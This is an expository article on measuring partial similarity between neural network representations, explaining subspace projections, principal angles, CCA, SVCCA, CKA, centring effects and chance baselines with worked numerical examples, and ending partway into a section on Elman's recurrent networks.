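# Partial similarity between neural network representations: comparing activations subspace by subspace

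## Activation space, subspaces and what partial similarity means

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units. Each unit holds a number, called its activation, and passes it to other units through weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs its task. The pattern of activations at a given moment contains what the network has extracted from its input, and researchers call this pattern a representation. Researchers in machine learning, cognitive science and neuroscience compare representations to find out whether two separately trained networks represent information in the same way, whether one network treats two situations alike, or whether a model's representations resemble brain activity.

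Representations are usually compared with a whole-space score, a single number computed from all the activations at once. But a task normally involves several aspects (distinctions or variables such as the current step, the wider context or the style of an image), and one activation pattern carries them together. For example, Botvinick and Plaut (2002), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a coffee-making network that holds context at several time-scales in a single internal pattern. Two such patterns can be partially similar, meaning that they are close in the part of the representation that carries one aspect and far apart in the part that carries another.

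Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) described this idea in *Distributed Representations*, using the example of how a network might store facts about apes. Every ape has the same pattern over one subgroup of units, which represents the type, and its own pattern over a second subgroup, which distinguishes it from other apes. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from all the active units change, so the fact carries over to gorillas through the shared subpattern. If it then turns out that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further learning removes the fact from the shared subpattern and leaves it attached to the subpattern specific to chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues note that this works only if one part of the pattern is identical for all apes, which is a more specific relation than similarity.

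In that sketch, the parts are groups of units. In trained networks, different aspects often do not correspond to separate groups of units, so defining a "part" requires some geometry.

### Units as axes

The list of all activation values in a layer at one moment is the activation vector, or state. Each state is a point in the activation space, also called state space, which has one axis per unit. Two activations fix a point on a sheet of graph paper, and three fix a point in a room. *Language as a dynamical system* (Elman, 1995) analysed a network that reads sentences word by word and has 70 units in its hidden layer, the layer between input and output, so each hidden state is a point with 70 coordinates. The distance between two such points is calculated as it is on graph paper, by taking the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates.

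The network's trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through as it processes a sentence. In Elman's network, the trajectories for "boy hears boy" and "boys hear boy" differ along a direction that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. They coincide once the network has processed the verb, because the subject's number no longer helps to predict the next word.

That direction is not the axis of any single unit. Elman remarks that information in such networks more often lies along dimensions that run across several hidden units. Hinton and colleagues called this a distributed representation, in which a pattern over many units represents each item and each unit helps represent many items.

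A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin, the point where all activations are zero. If the origin is a corner of a room, the plane of the floor is a subspace, and so is any tilted plane through that corner. The projection of a vector onto a subspace is the part of the vector that lies in the subspace, like the shadow an object casts on the floor when the light is directly overhead. To find a vector's position along a line, we take an arrow of length 1 that points along the line, multiply each coordinate of the vector by the matching coordinate of the arrow, and add the products. For a plane, we do this with two such arrows that lie in the plane at right angles to each other, which gives two positions.

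Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, point out that a rotation can spread two independent functions over every neuron while their subspaces stay distinct. They also warn that a distributed representation need not contain subspaces that selectively support different computations. Finding that every neuron responds to everything therefore doesn't show whether a network has such subspaces.

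Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, give a reason to expect an aspect to have a subspace of its own. Many features exclude each other. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, for example, it is not Bob. A network can pack such features into the same few dimensions with little loss, because no two are active at once. Features that often occur together interfere unless their directions are close to perpendicular. The possible values of one variable should therefore share a subspace, and different variables should have perpendicular subspaces. To test this, Huang and Hahn trained a small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature active per group. After training, directions from different groups were always perpendicular, and each group took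 up five dimensions. These features were constructed to fit the argument, so a large model trained on ordinary data may not separate variables as cleanly.

### Splitting a distance by aspect

Let $P$ be the projection onto the subspace for one aspect. Let $I$ be the operation that leaves a vector as it is, so that $I-P$ returns exactly what $P$ discards. Then for any two states $x$ and $y$

$$\|x-y\|^2=\|P(x-y)\|^2+\|(I-P)(x-y)\|^2,$$

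where the double bars mean length. This is Pythagoras' theorem. The two parts of the difference stand at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. Partial similarity is the case in which one term on the right is small and the other large.

Take a layer of three units in which the first two code the step of a task and the third codes its context, and consider three states:

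A = (2, 1, 3), B = (2, 1, −3), C = (−2, −1, 3).

The difference between A and B is (0, 0, 6), which lies entirely along the context axis. The difference between A and C is (4, 2, 0), which lies entirely in the step plane. Its length is the square root of 16 + 4, or about 4.47.

| Pair | Distance in the step plane | Distance in context | Whole-space distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
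| A and C | 4.47 | 0 | 4.47 |
| B and C | 4.47 | 6 | 7.48 |

Whole-space distance correctly places A nearer to C than to B, but this distance, given in the last column, does not show that A and B are at exactly the same step. The same problem arises with large models. Two language models may score as highly similar on ordinary sentences, but *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the score cannot distinguish agreement based on shared words from agreement that is sensitive to how the words combine into a meaning.

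Now rotate all three points together about the origin. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the old activations, one such rotation sets the new units to $(2a+b-2c)/3$, $(2a-2b+c)/3$ and $(-a-2b-2c)/3$. The states become

A = (−0.33, 1.67, −3.33), B = (3.67, −0.33, 0.67), C = (−3.67, 0.33, −0.67).

Every unit now changes with both the step and the context, so no unit belongs to either aspect. Distances are unchanged. For example, A and B differ by (−4, 2, −4), whose squares add up to 36, so they are still 6 apart. Each aspect still has its own subspace, now tilted relative to the unit axes. The context line points along (−2, 1, −2)/3, and projecting the three new states onto it gives 3, −3 and 3, the original context values. Someone who knew the right directions could recover the whole table this way, but the aspects would be hard to separate by inspecting the units one at a time.

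Rotations preserve the distances between examples, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, but stretching can change them. For example, halving the third activation in the original states shrinks the gap between A and B from 6 to 3, which makes B the nearer neighbour of A. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same point about cosine similarity, the standard measure of the angle between two vectors. Cosine similarity can change under an invertible linear map (a reversible mixing and stretching of the axes) even when the vectors represent the same information. If a matrix stretches one layer's activations and the inverse matrix corrects the weights that read them, the network's output stays the same.

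Scale still matters. Kornblith and colleagues argue that training by gradient descent is sensitive to scale, and that networks with different random starting weights end up with similar directions of largest variation. But the zeros in the table are more reliable than the ranking in its last column, because A and B match on the step however much the context axis is stretched, while whether A is nearer to C depends on the units of measurement.

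Separating step from context this way requires two further conditions. First, the layer must contain nothing besides step and context, because $I-P$ keeps everything outside the chosen subspace. This is true of the toy layer, but a real layer carries much more, so Saha and colleagues divide it into three blocks, one for each function and a residual block for the remainder. Second, the step plane and the context line must be orthogonal. Otherwise the squared distance would contain an extra term for the overlap between the two parts and would not divide cleanly into step and context. Saha and colleagues therefore treat functions that a rotation can separate and functions that require a more general linear map as different cases.

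### Same place, same shape, same subspace

The literature has no agreed name for partial similarity, and related terms differ in meaning. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses "partial feature overlap" for two systems that encode only some of the same features. Kornblith and colleagues write of a "shared subspace". In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues complain that work on "concept alignment" pursues different objectives under the same terminology. This may be partly because the fields involved are isolated from each other. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) found so little exchange between cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning that one field duplicates another's work.

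The loose vocabulary makes it easy to confuse three questions: whether two trajectories occupy the same place in a subspace, whether they have the same shape there, and whether two aspects or two networks use the same subspace.

Suppose one trajectory passes through (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1) in the step plane, and another through (5, 5), (7, 5) and (7, 6). Corresponding points are always 7.07 apart, but the trajectories have the same shape, because sliding the first by 5 along each axis puts it exactly on the second. Whether position or shape matters depends on the purpose. Position matters for a later unit that reads the first axis with a fixed weight, because the first trajectory starts at 0 on that axis and the second starts at 5. A researcher who wants to know whether the network relates the steps to one another in the same way would compare the trajectories' shapes.

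Neither comparison shows whether two trajectories occupy the same subspace. A third trajectory through (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 1) makes the same right-angled turn as the first, but in the plane of axes one and three, which shares only a line with the step plane. Conversely, two trajectories can span the same plane and not resemble each other in shape.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) compared groups of neurons in networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. Its measure, subspace match, looks for a set of neurons in each network such that weighted sums of either set can reproduce the other. Most convolutional layers (the layers that scan an image for local patterns) showed low similarity. *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (Johnson, 2019) responded with an example in which the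 match is 0 although the two representations are isomorphic as vector spaces, meaning that a reversible linear map carries one onto the other. The example proves less than it may seem to, because such a map exists between any two vector spaces of equal dimension. But Johnson is right that subspace match measures only whether the subspaces coincide, so two networks could score 0 and still arrange their examples alike.

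### One network in two contexts, or two networks

When a researcher compares two activation states of the same network, such as those at the same step in two contexts, the states have the same axes. The twelfth unit is the same unit in both, so it makes sense to subtract one state from the other and to use the same projection for both. The distances between A, B and C above are comparisons of this kind.

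In two different networks, the first unit of one need not correspond to the first unit of the other, and if the layers differ in width, their activations cannot be subtracted at all. If we treat the original and rotated versions of the example as two networks, state A is (2, 1, 3) in one and (−0.33, 1.67, −3.33) in the other. The distance between these vectors is 6.78, which is more than the distance between A and B in either network, even though both networks arrange the three states identically. So researchers must find a correspondence between the two activation spaces before comparing activations.

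One way to compare networks is to match their units. *Convergent Learning* (2015) matched neurons across independently trained networks, first one to one, then one to several, then group to group. Some of those groups were small subspaces, with four units from each network. Another way is to compare relations between inputs instead of coordinates. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes every model by a table of similarities among the same images. The table is the same size for models of any width, and rotations do not change it. In the toy example, the three pairwise distances form such a table, and they agree perfectly. Comparing relations does not remove the original problem, though. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which compares language models through the relations among 1,036 concepts, notes that agreement between whole tables could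 conceal particular concepts whose neighbours differ from model to model.

A correspondence must also be strict enough that some representations don't match. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score unaffected by any invertible linear map is the same for all representations with at least as many units as there are test examples. Their own comparison allowed only rotations and uniform rescaling. When they applied it to two image classifiers with different starting weights, the next-to-last layers, which had 64 units, agreed along roughly ten dimensions. The classifiers had learned to sort pictures into ten classes, which suggests that they agreed mainly on the distinctions the task required.

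## The geometry of comparing subspaces

Comparisons of activations start from a table with one row per input and one column per unit. A layer of $p$ units that processes $n$ inputs gives an $n \times p$ matrix $X$. Each row is an activation vector. Each column is also a vector: it lists one unit's responses to all the inputs, so it lies in a space with one axis per input. The column is the unit's response vector, and the space is response space. (Some papers use "activation vector" for the column, so the term has two opposite meanings in the literature.)

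In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed treating a layer as the subspace of response space spanned by its units' response vectors, which is the set of all weighted sums of those vectors. Separately trained networks can then be compared even though their units do not correspond, because each coordinate of response space corresponds to an input that both networks received. Layers of 64 and 512 units both give subspaces of the same $n$-dimensional space, as long as both networks received the same $n$ inputs in the same order.

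Subspaces of activation space can be compared only within one network. Comparing them tests whether the network uses the same directions in two contexts or at two stages of a task, and the two sets of inputs need not match. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016) makes this kind of comparison using recordings from the same neurons before and during a monkey's reach.

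Most of the geometry is the same in both spaces, but the axes have different meanings. The measures below assume centred data, in which each column's mean has been subtracted from it.

### Principal angles

One angle describes how two lines are oriented to each other, but two planes need two angles, and two $k$-dimensional subspaces need $k$. To find them, take the pair of unit-length vectors, one from each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. That angle is the first principal angle. Then repeat the search among vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen:

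$$\cos\theta_i=\max_{u_i,\,v_i}\; u_i^{\mathsf T}v_i,\qquad u_i\perp u_1,\dots,u_{i-1},\quad v_i\perp v_1,\dots,v_{i-1}.$$

The cosines can be computed directly, without a search. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first subspace, and the columns of $V$ do the same for the second, then the cosines are the singular values of $U^{\mathsf T}V$, the factors by which that matrix scales a set of perpendicular directions that it keeps perpendicular.

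In a three-unit layer, the plane of axes one and two and the plane of axes one and three share axis one, so the first angle between them is 0°. The remaining directions are axis two and axis three, so the second angle is 90°. If the second plane instead contains axis one and is tilted 30° out of the first plane, the angles are 0° and 30°. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* defines the angle between two subspaces as the smallest angle between any of their vectors, which suits a proof that requires two groups of neurons to have no direction in common. It would be misleading as a measure of similarity, because it is 0° for both pairs of planes.

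A common summary is the mean squared cosine,

$$\text{overlap}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i=\frac{\|U^{\mathsf T}V\|_F^2}{k},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The overlap is 0.5 for the first pair of planes and 0.875 for the second.

### The share of variance captured

Principal angles count every direction in a subspace equally, even if the data barely vary along some of them. Principal component analysis finds directions that can be weighted by how much the data vary along them. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on.

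Elsayed and colleagues used them to define an alignment index. Let $C_A$ be the covariance matrix of data set A, $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ its $k$ largest component variances, and $V_B$ a matrix whose columns are the top $k$ components of data set B. Then

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(V_B^{\mathsf T}C_AV_B)}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}.$$

The numerator sums A's variance along B's components. The denominator is the most variance that any $k$-dimensional subspace can capture from A, so the index runs from 0 to 1.

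Suppose A has variance 10 along axis one and variance 1 along axis two, and B's top two components are axes one and three. B's plane captures 10 of A's 11 units of variance, so the index is 10/11, or 0.91. If B's components were axes two and three instead, the index would be 1/11, or 0.09. The principal angles are 0° and 90° in both cases. The index also depends on which data set comes first. If B varies equally along axes one and three, A's plane captures only half of B's variance.

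The index also depends on the number of components, $k$. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (2025) points out that if $k$ equals the number of recorded neurons, the index is always 1, because the components then span the whole space. With $k=1$, the index can be low just because the two leading directions differ, even if the data sets share several others. That study used 15 components, a few more than the 10 to 12 dimensions that researchers usually assume for motor cortex, to make a low value harder to get.

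Between two networks, linear regression gives the corresponding quantity in response space. Predict every unit of $X$ as a weighted sum of the units of $Y$, and record the fraction of variance that the prediction explains. If the columns of $Q_Y$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the response vectors of $Y$, Kornblith and colleagues write this fraction as

$$R^2=\frac{\|Q_Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

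### Canonical correlation and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for one weighted sum of the units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds the next best pair, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network:

$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,z_i}\operatorname{corr}(Xw_i,\;Yz_i).$$

For centred data, the correlation between two response vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The canonical correlations are therefore the cosines of the principal angles between the two layers' subspaces in response space. Their mean, $\bar\rho$, is the usual whole-space score.

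Because CCA depends only on the subspaces, mixing or stretching the units of either network doesn't change the result. It also means that a direction that accounts for a millionth of the variance counts as much as the leading one. To address this, Raghu and colleagues introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which keeps only enough principal components of each layer to explain 99% of its variance, then applies CCA to those components and averages the correlations.

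An experiment with two image classifiers, trained from different starting weights, gave evidence that the discarded directions matter little for at least one task. When a 512-unit layer was restricted to its best 25 SVCCA directions, without retraining, the classifier was nearly as accurate as with all 512. Subspaces made of randomly chosen units, or of the most active units, needed far more dimensions to match that accuracy. But the task was to sort small pictures into ten classes, and overall accuracy on it is weak evidence about whether a direction carries some finer distinction.

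### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) begins with relations between inputs. The matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$ has an entry for every pair of inputs, the dot product of their activation vectors, which is large and positive when the two vectors are long and point the same way. $YY^{\mathsf T}$ holds the same information for the second network. Linear CKA treats the two matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Kornblith and colleagues show that this equals

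$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^{\mathsf T}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\mathsf T}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\mathsf T}Y\|_F}.$$

The numerator is now the sum of the squared dot products between every unit's response vector in one network and every unit's response vector in the other.

Rewriting the formula in terms of principal components shows what drives the score. Each component of $X$ has a pattern of values over the inputs, which we scale to a unit vector $u_i$, and a variance $\lambda_i$. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the patterns and variances for $Y$. Then

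$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i^{\mathsf T}v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

CKA compares every component of one network with every component of the other and weights the squared cosine between their patterns by the product of their variances. Two matching components of variance 10 add 100 to the numerator, while two of variance 1 add 1. Without the factors $\lambda_i\mu_j$, the double sum would be the sum of squared canonical correlations, so CKA and CCA use the same matches between patterns but weight them differently.

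### Two networks that share one pattern

Consider a task with two steps and two contexts, which makes four inputs. Three patterns can distinguish them:

| Input | Step | Context | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, context 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1, context 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Step 2, context 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Step 2, context 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each pattern has mean 0 and variance 1 (dividing by the number of inputs), and any two are orthogonal. The first network has one unit that follows the step pattern, multiplied by $\sqrt{10}$ so its variance is 10, and another that follows the context pattern with variance 1. The second network has the same step unit, but its other unit follows the combination pattern, also with variance 1.

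Of the four pairs of components, only the two step components match, so the numerator of CKA is 10 × 10 = 100. Each square root in the denominator is $\sqrt{10^2+1^2}=\sqrt{101}$, so CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. SVCCA also gives 0.5, because the small pattern holds 9% of the variance and the 99% variance threshold therefore keeps it. Regression from the second network explains 10/11, or about 0.91, of the first network's variance.

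Taken one aspect at a time, the answer is 1 for step and 0 for context. A weighted sum of the second network's units reproduces the step pattern exactly, but no weighted sum predicts the context any better than a constant would. (Multiplying the step and combination units together would recover the context. The second network does contain that information, but linear measures like these cannot detect it.)

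All three whole-space scores are averages of this 1 and this 0. CKA gives them weights of 100/101 and 1/101, regression 10/11 and 1/11, and mean CCA one half each. Changing the variance of the shared pattern, while the private patterns stay at 1, shows how far the scores can move although the aspects never change:

| Variance of shared pattern | CKA | Regression | Mean CCA | SVCCA (99% cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
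| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 |

The jumps in the last column occur where one pattern alone explains 99% of the variance and SVCCA discards the other. Kornblith and colleagues object to measures that are unaffected by stretching, like the one in the constant column, because they give the same score to networks that match only in their large components and to networks that match only in their small ones. CKA has the opposite weakness. One of the two networks has no linear code for the context, but a reader who saw only their CKA of 0.99 could conclude that they represent the task in the same way. A later section describes the same problem in trained networks where one feature dominates.

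### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two subspaces with nothing to do with each other still overlap. Take a unit vector in $d$ dimensions and a randomly oriented set of $d$ perpendicular axes. The squared lengths of the vector's projections onto those axes add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each is $1/d$ on average. A random $k$-dimensional subspace contains $k$ such axes and captures $k/d$ of the squared length. Averaging over the directions of a second $k$-dimensional subspace gives

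$$\mathbb E[\text{overlap}]=\frac kd.$$

Two random ten-dimensional subspaces in a layer of 100 units overlap by 0.1.

That figure assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is rarely true of activations. If the layer has 100 units but its activity varies only within 20 dimensions, equally in each, then two random ten-dimensional subspaces of that activity overlap by 10/20, or 0.5. An observed overlap of 0.3 would then be well below chance, although the first calculation would put it well above. Elsayed and colleagues therefore drew their random subspaces according to the covariance of the recorded data, which favors directions with more variance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) follows the same procedure with 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces and reports how many had a lower alignment index than the real data.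 This tests whether two subspaces overlap less than expected by chance. Testing whether they overlap more would require counting the random subspaces with a higher index.

In response space, $n$ inputs leave $n-1$ dimensions after centring. Two unrelated layers with $p$ units each, none of them redundant, span random $p$-dimensional subspaces, and their mean squared canonical correlation is about $p/(n-1)$. With 500 units and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.5. Once $p$ reaches $n-1$, both layers fill the whole space and every canonical correlation is 1. Adding units therefore raises the chance level in response space, because it enlarges the subspaces, but lowers it in activation space, because it adds dimensions to the space itself. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) left SVCCA out of its analysis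 of brain scans because the scans had far more measurement points than the 1,000 pictures shown.

CKA also has a chance level above zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that for two independent layers with $d_x$ and $d_y$ uncorrelated units of variance 1, measured on $n$ inputs, the squared entries of the covariance matrix between the layers add up to $d_xd_y/(n-1)$ on average. If both layers have $d$ such units, normalizing by each layer's comparison with itself gives a chance CKA of roughly $d/(n-1+d)$. For 500 units, this is 0.33 with 1,000 inputs and 0.09 with 5,000.

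Gröger and colleagues' remedy works for any score. They shuffle the inputs of one network, so that its response to one picture is paired with the other network's response to another, and calculate the score again. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of scores for unrelated networks. They set scores below a high percentile of that distribution to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. Many studies also compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. When a study reports the best match, the maximum must also be recalculated for each shuffle.

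The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks converge on a common representation as they grow, even when some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues found that after this calibration, most of the convergence in global scores such as CKA disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

Calibration does not help with partial similarity, though. Shuffling destroys every relation between the networks, so a score above the threshold shows only that they share something. If the example had 4,000 inputs with the same patterns instead of four, CKA would still be about 0.99 after calibration because of the step pattern alone.

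### What centring removes

Centring seems like a harmless preliminary, but it can delete one of the aspects under study. Suppose the state at step $t$ in context $c$ is

$$x_{c,t}=m+s_t+k_c,$$

where $m$ is a constant, $s_t$ depends only on the step and $k_c$ only on the context. The context thus moves the whole trajectory by a fixed amount. The mean of one trajectory over its steps is $m+\bar s+k_c$. Subtracting it leaves $s_t-\bar s$, which no longer contains the context.

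The two earlier trajectories that start at (0, 0) and (5, 5) have the same shape. Their means are (1.33, 0.33) and (6.33, 5.33), and after subtracting these, both trajectories run through (−1.33, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33) and (0.67, 0.67). The distance between them falls from 7.07 to 0, and their CKA and canonical correlations are all 1. The standard formulas centre each matrix, so a researcher who enters one trajectory as $X$ and the other as $Y$ removes any constant shift between contexts, perhaps unintentionally. The result is a comparison of shape, which is fine if shape was the question. If the context changes the steps in different ways, centring removes only the average change.

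Pooling the states from both contexts and subtracting a single mean keeps the shift, leaving $(s_t-\bar s)+(k_c-\bar k)$. A third option is to subtract the average over contexts at each step, which removes the step term and leaves only the context term, $k_c-\bar k$. Elsayed and colleagues did the equivalent for reaches in different directions, subtracting each neuron's average over all directions at every time point. *Uncertainty Shapes Neural Dynamics in Motor Cortex During Reaching* (2025) makes the same choice so that the subspaces capture activity that depends on reach direction and exclude activity common to all reaches. Subspaces found this way can be orthogonal even if the common activity lies in the same directions of state space throughout.

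Reordering the rows of both tables in the same way changes none of these scores. The scores compare the states that two networks pass through, but not the rules that carry one state to the next. Comparing those rules requires the separate methods for dynamics.

### From low similarity to shared large components

Researchers at first disagreed about whether separately trained networks learn similar representations at all. *Convergent Learning* compared four image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. In the first layer, some units had a counterpart in another network with a correlation close to 1, while the best match for others had a correlation of about 0.3. The study suggested that one network might use six units to cover a subspace of faces while another uses five. A one-to-one match would then leave one unit without a partner, even though both networks represent the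 same subspace.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* turned this idea into a measure called subspace match in 2018. Two groups of neurons match if the part of each neuron's response vector outside the other group's subspace is at most a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the vector's length. An algorithm starts with all the neurons and removes those that fail this test, repeating until none fail. The score is the proportion of neurons left. Most convolutional layers scored low, and in deep networks their scores fell almost to zero. Layers near the input and output scored higher, which the study attributes to both networks receiving the same pictures and having to produce the same labels.

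The algorithm keeps or removes whole neurons, so the score depends on how a pattern is spread over units. In the step-and-context example, the step units match and the other two do not, which gives a score of 0.5. If the second network's activation space is rotated by 45°, both its units mix the step pattern with the combination pattern, and about 0.30 of each unit's length lies outside the first network's subspace. With any tolerance stricter than this, the algorithm removes both units, and then removes the first network's step unit because it has nothing left to match. The score falls to 0, although CKA and the canonical correlations are unchanged. A layer full of mixed units could therefore score near zero even though it shares its largest patterns with the other network. The study left open whether the networks really differed or the measure was at fault.

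Johnson's 2019 counterexample uses two networks with two hidden neurons each. Over two inputs, both hidden neurons of one network have the response vector (1, 1), and both hidden neurons of the other have (1, 0). The output layer subtracts one neuron from the other, so both networks output 0, but their hidden layers span different lines. (The weights printed in the note do not produce these responses, though weights with an added constant could.) The two lines are 45° apart, so before centring the cosine between them is 0.71. A yes-or-no test for an exact match misses this partial similarity and gives a score of 0, the same as for perpendicular lines.

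Kornblith and colleagues, also in 2019, tested the measures on a problem with a known answer. They trained ten convolutional classifiers with the same architecture but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, regression 45.4%, and the better version of SVCCA 15.1%. But on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, every measure did reasonably well.

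They then examined which directions the networks had in common. They took each principal pattern of one network's similarity matrix and multiplied it by the other network's matrix. If the second network shares the pattern, the result points the same way and is stretched by a similar amount. This was true of the patterns with the most variance but not of the rest. The low scores of 2018 and the high scores of 2019 are therefore compatible, because such networks share a few large components and differ in many small ones. CKA gives most of its weight to the large components. The layer-matching test shows that this weighting works well for recognising layers, but it cannot show that the small components are unimportant.

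### Using several measures together

Later work has mostly stopped looking for a single correct score. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models, grouped into families by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each measure, they calculated how far the similarities within families exceeded those between families, in units of their spread. This separation was 3.91 for CKA and 3.95 for a closely related comparison of distance tables. Regression and SVCCA, which allow more flexible mappings, separated the families less well, at 2.09 and 1.02.

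Whether this result counts against canonical correlation depends on the goal. Models from different families may contain much the same linearly readable information but arrange it differently, and then a measure of shared subspaces should give them similar scores. Wu and colleagues leave open whether this or a flaw in the methods explains the result. They also combined the measures with a procedure that strengthens relations on which several measures agree. The combined score separated the families about three times as well as the best single measure. They recommend it for finding broad groups of models, but say the individual measures are still needed to find out which properties make two models similar.

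Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, likewise advise using several measures together. They prove that no formula can estimate CKA from a limited sample without bias, and they study a distance that can be estimated without bias. This distance is based on the difference between the two networks' similarity matrices, whereas CKA is a ratio. In the running example the squared distance is 101 + 101 − 2 × 100 = 2, up to a constant factor. The shared step pattern cancels, so the 2 comes only from the private patterns. But if the step pattern had variance 11 in one network and 10 in the other, the squared distance would rise to 3, although the networks would encode the same aspects as before. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity to scale may be a drawback.

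For brain recordings, where both neurons and stimuli are limited, they recommend sampling the two in similar numbers. The error in the estimated distance depends on $1/M+1/N$ for $M$ inputs and $N$ neurons, so increasing only one of them eventually stops reducing the error.

Reporting several scores would have given some warning in the example. A CKA of 0.99 with a mean canonical correlation of 0.5 indicates that the networks share their large patterns and differ in smaller ones. To learn that the shared pattern is the step and the missing one is the context, a researcher has to label the inputs by step and context and test each pattern separately.

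## Trajectories plotted inside a single recurrent network

The first evidence of partial similarity came from researchers who plotted the hidden states of one small network as it processed a sequence. They had written the sequences themselves, so they knew which step and context produced each state. They used simple recurrent networks, which combine each new input with a copy of the previous hidden state to produce a new hidden state and an output. Each state can therefore retain information about much earlier inputs.

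### Grammatical distinctions on separate components

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences made from a vocabulary of 23 items. Each word had its own arbitrary code, so the input did not mark words as nouns or verbs, or as singular or plural. Many sentences contained relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict a plural verb after "chases", the network has to retain that "boys" is plural while it processes a clause with a singular subject. After training, its predictions were close to the true next-word probabilities, with an average cosine of 0.852.

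To find out how the network did this, Elman carried out a principal component analysis of the hidden states and plotted trajectories along individual components. Several of them separated grammatical distinctions:

| Components | Distinction |
|---|---|
| 2 | Whether the main subject is singular or plural |
| 1 and 3 | Whether a noun is subject or object, and whether a verb requires, allows or excludes an object |
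| 4 | Noun or verb |
| 1 and 11 | Main clause or relative clause, and how deeply the clause is embedded |

Neither of the test sentences "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" was in the network's training data. Both contain the words "who boys chase", but along component 2 their trajectories stay apart throughout those words and meet only at the main verb.

In the plane of components 1 and 11, the subject, verb and object of "boy chases boy" each have a characteristic position. A relative clause traces roughly the same pattern, shifted left and slightly down, and a clause inside that clause is shifted again. The network thus represents the roles within a clause by the pattern's shape and the clause's depth by the pattern's position. This code became unreliable after about three levels of embedding.

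Total distance would give little sign of such a shift. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, the average squared distance between two randomly chosen states is

$$\mathbb E\,\|x-y\|^2=2\sum_{i=1}^{70}\lambda_i,$$

so each component contributes in proportion to its variance. The eleventh can contribute at most one eleventh of the total, or 9%, and it reaches that limit only if the first eleven are equal and the rest are zero. Suppose it contributes 2%. Two states that differ only along component 11 would then look almost identical to a whole-space score, and two states that match only there would look nearly as far apart as a random pair. Plotting components 1 and 11 leaves out the other 68 contributions, and the displacement becomes visible.

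One weakness of the method is that someone has to choose the components. Principal component analysis takes no account of grammar, so a component need not correspond to one aspect. Component 1, for example, appears in two rows of the table. The 70 components also form 2,415 possible pairs, so someone who searched through enough of them could find an appealing figure by luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation here because Elman found the same displacement in all sentences of the same grammatical form, although he did not compare the result with a chance level.

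### States shaded by earlier context

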